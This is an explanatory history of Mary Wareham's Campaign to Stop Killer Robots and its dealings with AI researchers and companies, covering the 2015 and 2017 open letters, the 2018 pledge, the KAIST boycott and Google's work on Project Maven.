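# Mary Wareham and the Technology Sector: AI Researchers' Pledges, Project Maven and Company Commitments on Autonomous Weapons

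## Wareham's campaign and its first allies in robotics, 2012 to early 2015

Mary Wareham is a New Zealand disarmament campaigner who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots from its start in 2012 until March 2021. The campaign is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Only governments can make such a treaty, but people in universities and companies have much of the knowledge needed to build the weapons, so the campaign also sought their support from its first year.

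Wareham campaigned against landmines before she turned to autonomous weapons. She told Victoria University of Wellington, where she took a master's degree in political science, that growing up amid New Zealand's protests against nuclear testing had taught her that principled foreign policy "comes from public pressure". In 1996 she moved to Washington to work for the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, where she helped Jody Williams coordinate the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The next year 122 countries banned the weapon, and Williams and the campaign shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Wareham joined Human Rights Watch in 1998. There, according to her staff profile, *Mary Wareham*, she set up and coordinated Landmine Monitor, a research project that checks whether states keep to the Mine Ban Treaty. From 2006 to 2008 she worked at Oxfam New Zealand towards the treaty against cluster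 munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area.

In October 2012 Human Rights Watch invited a dozen activists from a handful of organisations to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence, and they agreed to start a campaign. They had no funds, staff or website, and pundits mocked the name. In *Passing the Baton*, Wareham recalls that she and her colleagues still trusted their "tried and tested methodology", and that government officials, including serving officers, asked the campaigners what had taken them so long. The campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013. Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) calls for a ban on developing, producing and using autonomous weapons, through a treaty and national laws.

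### What the campaign wanted to ban

Unlike an ordinary armed drone, an autonomous weapon selects its own targets. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone may sit on another continent but still watches the video, decides that a particular truck is a military target and fires. Operators would instead give an autonomous drone an area to search and a description of what to look for. Its software would compare sensor data with the description and attack when the two matched, without a person choosing the specific target.

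*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorts robotic weapons by their level of human involvement. With a human "in the loop", the robot fires only on command. With a human "on the loop", the robot selects targets and fires by itself, but a human supervises and can override it. With a human "out of the loop", the robot does both without human input. The report classifies out-of-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, along with on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is too limited to make a practical difference.

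That addition matters because a person can be present and still have no control. Human Rights Watch cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but wrote that oversight would not work if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". The campaign's own standard, meaningful human control, is meant to address the same problem by requiring a person to control how targets are identified, selected and attacked. By 2018 Human Rights Watch treated a legal requirement for such control as equivalent to a ban.

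Nobody had settled how much control is "meaningful". Stephen Goose, who directed the arms division where Wareham worked, admitted this in a January 2015 speech to AI researchers, *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (Goose, 2015). He said that neither term had an agreed definition and that treaty negotiators leave definitions until last. That is probably true of diplomacy, but without an agreed definition, any company wanting to support the campaign in those years had to write its own.

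### Geneva and the consensus rule

The campaign took its demand to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which states agree separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its members decided in November 2013 to take up autonomous weapons and held the first talks in Geneva in May 2014. Goose called this "lightning speed" by diplomatic standards. CCW states had set an encouraging precedent in 1995 by banning blinding laser weapons in advance, after initial opposition from the United States and others.

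The CCW decides by consensus, so in practice any one of its 128 parties (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026) can block a proposal, even if a large majority supports it. Supporters also keep weakening their own drafts long before the final session to win the objectors' agreement. At the CCW's review conference of November 2026, a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had the backing of a clear majority. Løvold, who works for the advocacy group Lex International, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) how Russia refused the word "negotiate" until, at half past three in the morning, "elaborate" replaced it and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed.

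Landmine campaigners had met the same obstacle. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that the process that produced the Mine Ban Treaty took off outside the CCW after a single failed conference in 1996. Opponents of cluster munitions also left the CCW after one attempt, but the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for a decade of conferences.

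### What researchers and companies could add

A campaign in that position has to persuade reluctant governments, or make the weapon harder to build and more embarrassing to own. Technical experts can help with either. Whether a machine can tell an enemy fighter from a frightened civilian is partly an engineering question, and a defence ministry can dismiss an activist's answer more easily than a roboticist's. Engineers can also refuse to work on the weapon, and a respectable company's refusal adds to the stigma around it. Goose thought this stigma could restrain even governments that never join a treaty.

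Human Rights Watch had already used this approach with the landmine industry. In 1996 and 1997 it identified 47 US companies that had made antipersonnel mines, their parts or their delivery systems, and wrote to each asking it to renounce any future involvement. According to its *Exposing the Source* (1997), 17 agreed, 17 refused in writing and 13 sent no written reply. Motorola was the first to agree, after a film shot in Cambodia showed one of its chips inside a Chinese mine. It consulted Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, the group Wareham joined in 1996, and then sent its plants a forty-page manual on the new policy. Several smaller firms copied Motorola's wording almost exactly.

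The companies that refused were named in print. In its *Recommendations* of the same year, Human Rights Watch suggested protest letters, shareholder resolutions and vigils at company plants. It also asked competitors not to take over the work that a company had renounced, and asked universities that had done research on mines to stop. By April 2000, nineteen companies had renounced mine work, according to Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines*.

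These promises cost the companies fairly little. Human Rights Watch found that mines did not seem to bring any US company a significant part of its income, and it believed that US production had stopped in November 1996. A company with a growing military robotics business would give up more by making a similar promise.

A second problem with the model is that software, unlike a mine, has many uses. Makers of mine components had already made a similar complaint. Vishay Intertechnology, which sold basic electronic parts, replied that in many cases it knew neither the final customer nor the purpose. Human Rights Watch answered that a company could at least promise, as Motorola had, not to *knowingly* sell parts for use in mines.

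The complaint is much stronger when the part is software. A mine has one purpose, and someone in the supply chain orders a chip to put in it. Software that recognises vehicles can go into a self-driving car, a rescue drone or a weapon, and in a weapon it can either advise a human operator or replace one. An army may be able to switch between the two by changing a setting after delivery. A developer could therefore fully keep a promise like Motorola's and still have supplied the software that replaces the operator.

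Goose's solution was to limit the ban on research and development. In 2015, Goose said it should cover technology that "can only be used for fully autonomous weapons", or that its makers explicitly intend for them. That rule exempts civilian robotics and other military robotics, but it also exempts nearly all general-purpose AI, including the parts an autonomous weapon would need most.

### The scientists' call of 2013

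The first organised support from the field came through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which roboticists, ethicists and others had formed in 2009. ICRAC co-founded the campaign, and in October 2013 it published a statement signed by 272 computer scientists, engineers, roboticists and others in 37 countries. The press release, *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots* (Sharkey, 2013), lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern machine learning, and James Hendler, a former chief scientist of an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It also lists Wareham as the campaign's press contact, next to Noel Sharkey, ICRAC's chair.

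*The Scientists' Call* (Sauer, 2012), a page that ICRAC later updated, gives the full text. The signers worried that robots would blur human responsibility for the use of force. They saw no clear scientific evidence that robot weapons could identify targets accurately, understand a situation or judge proportionate force, or that they were likely to in the foreseeable future. They also warned that opposing sides' algorithms could interact in unpredictable ways that might start or escalate a conflict. They therefore called for a ban on developing and deploying these weapons, and added that decisions about violent force "must not be delegated to machines".

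The call's point about missing evidence gets weaker as machines improve at recognising things, but its principle that a human should make the decision holds however good the machines become. A government that accepted only the point about evidence would have a reason to wait and see, which was the opposite of what the signers wanted.

The signers asked states for a ban but made no promises about their own research, grants or employers. The campaign used their standing at once. In a release that month, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) cited the 272 names and quoted Sharkey telling governments to listen to the experts before it was too late. The CCW's decision to hold talks came a few weeks later, but it is hard to say how much the scientists contributed to it, since a UN special rapporteur had already called for national moratoria and France was already expected to propose the topic.

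### Clearpath Robotics draws a line

On 13 August 2014, Clearpath Robotics became the first company to support the campaign. The five-year-old firm in Kitchener, Canada, had 56 employees and made autonomous vehicles for customers that included the Canadian and US defence departments. It began as a group of engineering graduates building a robot to clear minefields. According to Robohub's *Clearpath’s public stance on Killer Robots sets precedence in corporate responsibility* (2014), the staff spent a Friday afternoon before Christmas 2013 debating autonomous weapons, the company polled them, and its chief technical officer, Ryan Gariepy, drafted an open letter.

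The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) reproduces the letter, in which Clearpath called for an international ban and said it would not manufacture "weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop", meaning systems in which "a human does not make the final decision" before a machine takes a potentially lethal action. It said it would continue to supply armed forces with autonomous systems, especially for logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue, where the technology also had direct civilian uses.

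Clearpath's letter was both a company commitment and a statement of support for a treaty. As written, the commitment was looser than the campaign's standard. If a robot found and chose a target, then prompted a soldier to press a button, a human would have made the final decision, though perhaps not a meaningful one. The letter also had no provision for checking how customers later used Clearpath's vehicles.

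Gariepy took a harder line in conversation than the text required. At the 2015 UN talks in Geneva, where Gariepy spoke at a side event, a writer for The New Atlantis (2015) asked about a client who wanted help only with an autonomous tank's navigation, not its guns. Gariepy would refuse, because the client had just admitted that the tank was an autonomous weapon. The writer then asked about a privately owned drone armed with a taser, and about a patented algorithm that would steer a missile away from people. Gariepy stopped there, saying, "I don't want to think about all that. I have a business to run." Gariepy wanted a law, but said that without one an entrepreneur could settle such cases as they came up.

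This is a rather good argument for the treaty, and it came from Clearpath, the campaign's best corporate ally. A company can decide for itself what a voluntary promise means. Gariepy also said that the pledge had helped Clearpath recruit top engineers, and The New Atlantis doubted that the firm had more to lose than to gain from the publicity. If that doubt is justified, the pledge is weaker evidence that Clearpath made a sacrifice, but better evidence that other companies could make a similar pledge without hurting their business.

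The campaign treated Clearpath much as the landmine campaigners had treated Motorola. It described the firm as probably the first company to make such a declaration and urged others to follow. Mines Action Canada, a founding member of the campaign, said Clearpath had "set the ethical standard for robotics companies around the world". American campaigners had used similar words about Motorola in 1996.

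### Goose at the AAAI conference

Clearpath and the scientists' call both came up again in January 2015, when Goose addressed the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, in Austin, Texas. Goose knew that this audience had reason to doubt any claim that machines would never manage something. Goose conceded that nobody could prove technology would not fix the problems with autonomous weapons, but added that nobody could prove it would. Goose then appealed to the precautionary principle in international law, which requires whoever wants to take a possibly harmful step to show that it is safe.

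Goose also argued against restricting the weapons instead of banning them. Once countries had them, Goose said, armies that had agreed to use them only in certain places or for certain missions would be tempted to go further in the heat of battle. AI researchers had no special authority on how armies would behave, but Goose wanted their technical advice on making a ban effective and their public support for it.

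Goose invited everyone present to consider signing the scientists' call, noting that it went further than a recent open letter in which hundreds of AI professionals had asked for "beneficial" research. Goose's larger request was for AAAI, whose charter refers to the "responsible use" of AI, to issue a statement opposing fully autonomous weapons. Goose said such a statement would be "extremely influential". Researchers published their own letter on the subject six months later.

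## AI researchers' letters and pledges, 2015 to 2018

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, came up with the idea for the letter, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). He already sat on a regional committee of Human Rights Watch when the organisation emailed him in February 2013 to ask for support for its new campaign. The email puzzled him, and he suggested starting with a professional code that would tell computer scientists not to design algorithms that can decide to kill humans. Two years later he addressed the CCW as an expert. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell recalls that the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela received the talk very well, but the Americans and British did not. He decided that supporters of a treaty would need more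 than PowerPoint presentations.

### The open letter of July 2015

Russell and Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, announced the letter on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, hosted it and verified the signatures. The next day, *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), a post by the physicist and FLI co-founder Max Tegmark, reported that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 others had signed. By January 2016, 3,037 researchers had signed, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). Russell later gave totals of 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others, which means about one signer in seven came from the field. Those researchers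 included Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, 21 of the lab's staff, and at least 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics societies, but the press was more interested in Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives the example of an armed quadcopter that can search for and kill people who meet certain criteria. Its definition of autonomous weapons excludes cruise missiles, and drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions. The signers asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

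The campaign wanted a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, so the word "offensive" was a concession. The defence analyst Paul Scharre pointed out in the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) that more than 30 countries already had human-supervised systems that could find and shoot at incoming threats to ships, vehicles or bases. Russell told Communications of the ACM (2015) that nobody was discussing a treaty against smart anti-missile missiles, since they don't kill anyone. But "offensive" is a poor word for that distinction, because a robot gun guarding a border is defensive and kills people.

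The letter defines neither "offensive" nor "meaningful human control". Walsh said the organisers had deliberately left autonomy imprecise to allow room for bargaining at the end of any negotiation. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch had told AI researchers much the same in January.

The signers also made no promises about their own work. Russell said a signer could in theory develop AI weapons and still consistently argue for a ban, for instance if the weapons were meant to defend a country against an unprovoked AI attack by a larger enemy. The campaign welcomed the letter the day it was released. Its announcement began by describing a call for a ban on autonomous weapons, omitting the word "offensive", and quoted the full phrase only further down.

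### The arms-race argument

The signers' case for a ban runs as follows:

1. Armies could deploy autonomous weapons within years, legal questions aside.
2. If any major military power pushes ahead, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
3. Unlike nuclear weapons, these weapons need no costly or rare raw materials, so every significant military power will be able to mass-produce them. They will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
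4. Cheap and plentiful weapons reach the black market, and then terrorists, dictators and warlords.
5. Such buyers would find them ideal for assassinations, for subduing populations and for killing members of one ethnic group.

The signers concluded that governments should prevent an AI arms race. They added that just as most chemists have no interest in building chemical weapons, most AI researchers do not want to build AI weapons, or to face a public backlash because others built them.

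This argument holds even if machines become good at telling soldiers from civilians, unlike part of the scientists' call of 2013. Better recognition even increases the danger, since a machine has to recognise people well to kill selectively. Russell came to think that the earlier focus on accidental targeting had been a strategic mistake, and preferred to appeal to governments' self-interest. A shipping container might hold a million small armed quadcopters, and no state gains if anyone can buy such weapons. Russell had in mind the precedent of Richard Nixon, who renounced biological weapons in 1969 after becoming convinced that they would reduce American security.

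Evan Ackerman, the robotics editor of IEEE Spectrum, disagreed within days. Ackerman had already opposed a pre-emptive ban in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*. In the new article, which Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes at length, Ackerman mainly argued that nobody can prevent armed autonomous robots from existing and that they may become better than soldiers at deciding when to shoot. Sensors, Ackerman reasoned, can check whether a person has a weapon, is pointing it or has fired it. Ackerman compared the robots to self-driving cars, which he wrote would be worth having if they were even 5 percent safer than human drivers, and asked whether we are not obliged to develop armed robots if they could reduce casualties.

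Gizmodo's writer, who had signed the letter, replied that it covered only weapons beyond meaningful human control. This does not fully answer Ackerman, whose robots would also make their own decisions. Russell argues more convincingly that the casualty argument assumes armies would use autonomous weapons much as they use drones now. If more parties used them, more often and in murkier situations, civilian deaths could rise even though each attack was more accurate. For example, if a weapon halved the civilian deaths per attack but armies attacked three times as often, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

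As evidence that a ban could work, Walsh cited blinding lasers, which states banned and which, Walsh said, no arms company now sells. Tegmark cited biological weapons. These precedents show that states sometimes give up weapons they could build, but the comparison holds only partly, since an autonomous drone may differ from a remotely controlled one only in software. In IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics admitted to finding no single feature that turns a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one and that an outsider could easily audit.

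Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on the Pentagon's own policy for such weapons, pressed the point about definitions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018), he says that if a missile searches for a tank for one minute within one kilometre, a human has in effect chosen the target, but if it can search for eight hours over a thousand kilometres, nobody has. Human control is lost somewhere between the two, but the right limit for tanks in a city would be wrong for ships at sea. Scharre had also studied past attempts to ban weapons and found that the successful ones tended to have a clear rule. Walsh's vagueness is less of a problem than this suggests, because Scharre's own example of a clear rule, the cluster munitions treaty, has a simple prohibition and a complicated definition that countries negotiated beforehand.

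The sharpest dispute was about terrorists' use of autonomous weapons. In November 2017 Russell and FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which unknown attackers use swarms of tiny drones to kill members of the US Congress and university students. Scharre, who works at the Washington think tank CNAS, wrote in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) that the film was effective propaganda but failed as an argument. Mind Matters (2018) reports that Scharre objected to four assumptions: that governments will mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. If governments can keep such weapons from terrorists, the third and fourth steps of the 2015 argument become much less certain. Russell, Tegmark and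 two colleagues replied point by point, and Scharre thanked them for it in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018).

Later events support the first step of the letter's argument. When Russell presented the film in Geneva, the Russian ambassador objected angrily that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Russell cites a 2021 UN report according to which Turkish-made Kargu drones autonomously hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The drones had reached the civil war there despite a UN arms embargo, which also gives some support to the worry about proliferation, although the reported attacks were still far from the massacres in the film.

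### The founders' letter of August 2017

Walsh released a second letter on 21 August 2017 in Melbourne, at an IJCAI meeting he helped to run. A CCW group of governmental experts was due to begin formal talks that day, but the UN had cancelled the meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions. Walsh told IEEE Spectrum that the letter was meant to show that industry shared the researchers' concerns and to get the talks moving.

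The Future of Life Institute's press release *Killer robots* (2017) reports that 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries signed the letter, and calls it the first joint stance by companies on the issue. Gariepy signed first. Other signatories included Musk, Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and the machine learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

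*An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) said that its signatories felt "especially responsible" because others might repurpose their companies' technology for autonomous weapons. The letter offered the diplomats technical advice and urged them to find means to prevent an arms race and protect civilians. It ended by asking states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

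The letter does not contain the word "ban", but the press release uses it in both the headline and the first sentence, and many news reports followed the press release. The Cipher Brief's *Killer Robots Drive Concern, Odds Ban Less Clear* cites the law scholar Rebecca Crootof's view that the omission was clearly intentional, and infers that the signers did not agree on a solution. That seems likely, since Walsh and Gariepy both said publicly that they wanted a ban and so had presumably accepted a vaguer text to get more founders to sign.

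Not everyone who signed the 2015 letter firmly supported a ban. Mary-Anne Williams, a roboticist in Sydney who had signed it, told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that enforcing a ban would be "highly problematic". She feared that a ban might stop countries like Australia from developing defensive killer robots, although the letter had not asked for that.

Other researchers approached their own governments. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) records that 116 Belgian scientists called on their government on 6 December 2017 to support a ban on weapons without meaningful human control. Such a request is at least addressed to a specific government, which can accept or refuse it.

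### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018, KAIST, a leading South Korean research university, opened a centre for defence and AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. The centre worried both the campaign and the researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott KAIST* (2018) cites a Korean newspaper report that the partners meant to join a global competition to develop autonomous arms.

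Wareham wrote to South Korea's foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, on 5 March and copied the letter to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin. In the letter, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) published, she noted that KAIST's announcement listed projects on command and decision systems and on tracking and recognising objects, and asked whether anyone intended to weaponise them. She reminded the minister that South Korea had told the CCW in 2015 that it was wary of weapons that remove meaningful human control. She asked the government to explain itself at the April talks and to pass a national law against developing such weapons.

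Walsh and colleagues from 30 countries, among them Hinton, Bengio and Russell, instead put pressure on the university by declaring a boycott in the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects until Shin assured them that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". They had asked for this assurance privately but had not received it.

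Shin gave that assurance almost at once. Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018) reports that KAIST denied any such intention when a reporter asked about the letter, which the researchers had planned to release on 4 April. Crowder (2018) reports in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Walsh at first said the statement left some questions unanswered. But the 56 signers soon accepted the statement and ended the boycott.

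A month had passed since Wareham's letter, and Shin made the public promise only when the boycott became news. The researchers could withhold visits and collaboration that a university needs, while a foreign ministry can ignore a campaigner's letter with few consequences. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory. He was right, but a boycott of the laboratory alone would have troubled Shin much less.

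The researchers' gains are harder to judge. Shin repeated their phrase about meaningful human control, which they had not defined, and nobody arranged to check the centre's work. According to GlobalSpec's *University Boycotted Over 'Killer Robots'*, Shin said the work with Hanwha concerned logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. That list omits the object tracking and command systems that had worried Wareham. The boycott letter also did not ask for any promise from Hanwha, which the researchers said had developed an autonomous sentry robot.

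### The pledge of July 2018

Three months later, FLI asked researchers and companies to make a commitment of their own, the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, which Tegmark announced on 18 July 2018 at IJCAI in Stockholm. Walsh was again among the organisers. Conn (2018) reported in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* that over 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed. By the end of the month FLI counted over 220 organisations and 2,800 individuals, and by August 2026 its page showed 5,218 signatures in all.

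The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) calls on governments to create strong international norms, regulations and laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Since these do not yet exist, the signers promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. This promise is close to the code of conduct that Russell had proposed to Human Rights Watch five years earlier. Besides the earlier concern about an arms race, the signers argue that machines should not take lives when others, or nobody, would be culpable, and that the weapons would make killing less risky and harder to trace.

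Conn's announcement puts limits on the promise that are not in the pledge's text. It exempts today's remotely controlled drones and systems that only defend against other weapons. It also describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one where no person makes the final decision to use lethal force. Like Clearpath's 2014 promise, that description leaves out a machine that needs only a soldier to press a button.

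| | Letter, July 2015 | Letter, August 2017 | Pledge, July 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Russell, Walsh, Tegmark and FLI | Walsh | FLI, with Walsh |
| Signers | 3,037 researchers and over 17,000 others (January 2016) | 116 company founders (August 2017) | Over 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals (July 2018) |
| Request to governments | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | "Find a way to protect us all" | Strong norms, regulations and laws |
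| Exclusions | Cruise missiles, remotely piloted drones, defensive weapons | None stated | Today's drones and defences against other weapons, in the announcement only |
| Signers' own promise | None | Technical advice | No part in, or support for, lethal autonomous weapons |

Tegmark said that AI leaders were "shifting from talk to action". But the pledge required little of many signers, such as University College London and the Swedish AI Society, which were very unlikely to start making weapons anyway. It also has no means of enforcement. Signers do not report on their work, nobody inspects it, and the only penalty for breaking the pledge is embarrassment. Nor does the pledge define "support", which matters most for people who write general-purpose software.

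Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, but Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research and machine learning, signed as an individual. An individual's signature does not commit their employer, although a senior engineer who refuses to work on a project can still cause problems for the company.

### Wareham's figure of 4,500 experts

In a March 2019 statement for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Wareham told diplomats at the CCW that over 4,500 AI experts had signed open letters since 2015 asking for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons. She named Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun, who had won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, that week.

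Wareham's figure is supported, but her description of what the experts wanted is too broad. The 2015 letter alone is enough to account for the figure, since Russell later counted 4,667 researchers among its signers. Those researchers asked for a ban only on offensive autonomous weapons. The founders who signed the 2017 letter did not ask for a ban, and the pledge's signers asked for "laws", which could mean restrictions short of a ban. Adding up the signatures on all the texts would also count people like Russell, Bengio and Musk more than once. Wareham could have accurately said that over 4,500 researchers wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, though a hostile delegate might then have asked her what "offensive" meant.

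Walsh believed that the 2015 letter had helped start the formal UN talks, and it may have, though the CCW had been discussing the subject since 2014. The states that mattered most were not persuaded. Wareham reported that France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States refused to negotiate any new law at the April 2018 meeting. Four more countries joined the campaign's list of ban supporters, bringing it to 26, but one of them, China, wanted to ban only the weapons' use, not their development or production. By March 2019 Wareham was telling delegates that the campaign's faith in the CCW was "rapidly dissipating".

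### What surveys of researchers found

Researchers choose whether to sign an open letter, so even thousands of signatures are weak evidence of what those who did not sign think. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked whether respondents supported or opposed researchers in their country working on lethal autonomous weapons for its military, surveillance technology for its intelligence agencies, or logistics algorithms for its military. Each respondent was asked about two of the three. The survey's definition of the weapons was close to the campaign's. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on these weapons, but were less opposed to the other uses, particularly logistics.

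CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked a broader question when it surveyed 160 AI professionals in US industry about working on AI projects with Pentagon funding. FedScoop reports that 38 percent were positive, 39 percent neutral and 24 percent negative. CSET found that only 7 percent felt extremely negative. The centre had sent the survey to several thousand people, so those who replied may not be typical. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) discusses an earlier study in which professionals' most common reasons for avoiding such projects were discomfort with how the Pentagon would use the technology and concern about causing harm.

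The RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much work for the Pentagon, surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. At least a third of the respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*.

These results are compatible, because a researcher can oppose a machine that chooses whom to kill and still be content to write supply software for the army, as the 2018 pledge allows. Wareham could fairly claim that the field disliked autonomous weapons, but not that it refused military work. All three surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and opinion may have shifted since. They also provide little evidence about intermediate cases, such as software that finds objects in drone video for a human analyst.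 That work divided Google in 2018, and it does not fit neatly into any of Zhang and colleagues' three categories.

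## Project Maven and the Google employees' protest, 2018

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Allen (2017), a defence analyst at CNAS, wrote that a team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of one drone's output. Analysts spent much of their time counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet, and nobody ever looked at most of the video.

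Maven's team wanted software to count objects in video. People first labelled more than 150,000 images by hand, and the team used these images to train a neural network to find similar objects in new video. According to the US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, the network was to recognise 38 classes of object at first. It would flag objects for a human analyst to check. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the project, hoped this would let one analyst do two or three times as much work, and said AI "will not be selecting a target" in combat any time soon.

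The first algorithms went into use in December 2017, and Allen reported strong praise from military users. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, gives a less flattering account. Special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and more than half of its early detections were wrong. During one raid, though, it detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Manson's version is probably closer to the truth, because she later interviewed hundreds of people, while Allen was writing within weeks of the launch.

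### One detector, with and without a person

Suppose the detector draws a box around a vehicle in drone footage and labels it "truck" with 90 percent confidence. A second program then works out where the truck is on a map. Maven's team had already paired its detector with such a program, called Minotaur, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

When people make the decision, the box goes to an analyst, who watches the video and may notice that the truck is full of children. If the analyst concludes that the truck belongs to Islamic State, a commander decides whether to attack, and if so, a pilot fires. An engineer could replace all three people with a rule to attack any truck in this area if the confidence is at least 90 percent. The detector's code would be the same in both cases.

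Under the campaign's definition, a drone that automatically attacks every detection above a set threshold is an autonomous weapon. Maven was not one, because it sent its detections to an analyst. The difference matters a great deal when the detector is poor. If half of its detections are wrong, a careful analyst discards about half, while the drone attacks every one above the threshold.

The case of a careless analyst is harder to judge. Kraus cites an officer who described approving the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Because a person intervened, the definition arguably does not apply, but it is hard to call this meaningful human control.

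### Wareham's letter to Google

In February 2018 Wareham spoke on a panel about AI and war at the Munich Security Conference. In another discussion there, someone asked Eric Schmidt, until recently executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, about banning autonomous weapons. Schmidt replied that the technologies had "serious errors" and "should not be used in life decisions". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Munich Security Conference* points out that Schmidt did not support any legally binding measure.

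In an article for Human Rights Watch on 7 March, Wareham quoted Schmidt and argued that neither statements of intent nor codes of conduct for programmers could replace new law. She did not mention Maven. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, published by Gizmodo, had made Google's part in the project public only the day before. It also noted that Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, and that the board's members had advised on Maven. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) reported that Google had won the work in September 2017 through a staffing company, ECS Federal, an arrangement that hid Google's role from the public.

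Wareham wrote to Alphabet's president, Sergey Brin, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, within a week. Her letter, published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), is dated 13 March, although the campaign has since called it the 12 March letter. She was concerned that software which identifies objects could soon be identifying "targets" as a basis for lethal force. She made three requests:

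1. Google should explain its involvement in Maven, and the "policies and safeguards" it said it was developing.
2. Google should publicly support a treaty to prohibit fully autonomous weapons.
3. Google should adopt a public policy against work "aimed at the development and acquisition" of such weapons.

She did not ask Google to leave Maven, which is consistent with the campaign's definition. She also reminded the two executives of their companies' earlier statements. Pichai had told the World Economic Forum in January that countries needed to "demilitarize AI". DeepMind, whose staff had signed the 2015 letter, had told a UK parliamentary committee in 2016 that it supported a treaty ban. In her second request, she was therefore asking Google to adopt a position that part of Alphabet already held.

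Google replied in April with a statement, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Google, other companies must endorse ban* quotes. Google said the work was "for non-offensive purposes" and used open-source software available to any Google Cloud customer. It said the software flagged images for human review and was meant to save lives and spare people tedious work. The reply partly met Wareham's first request but did not address the other two.

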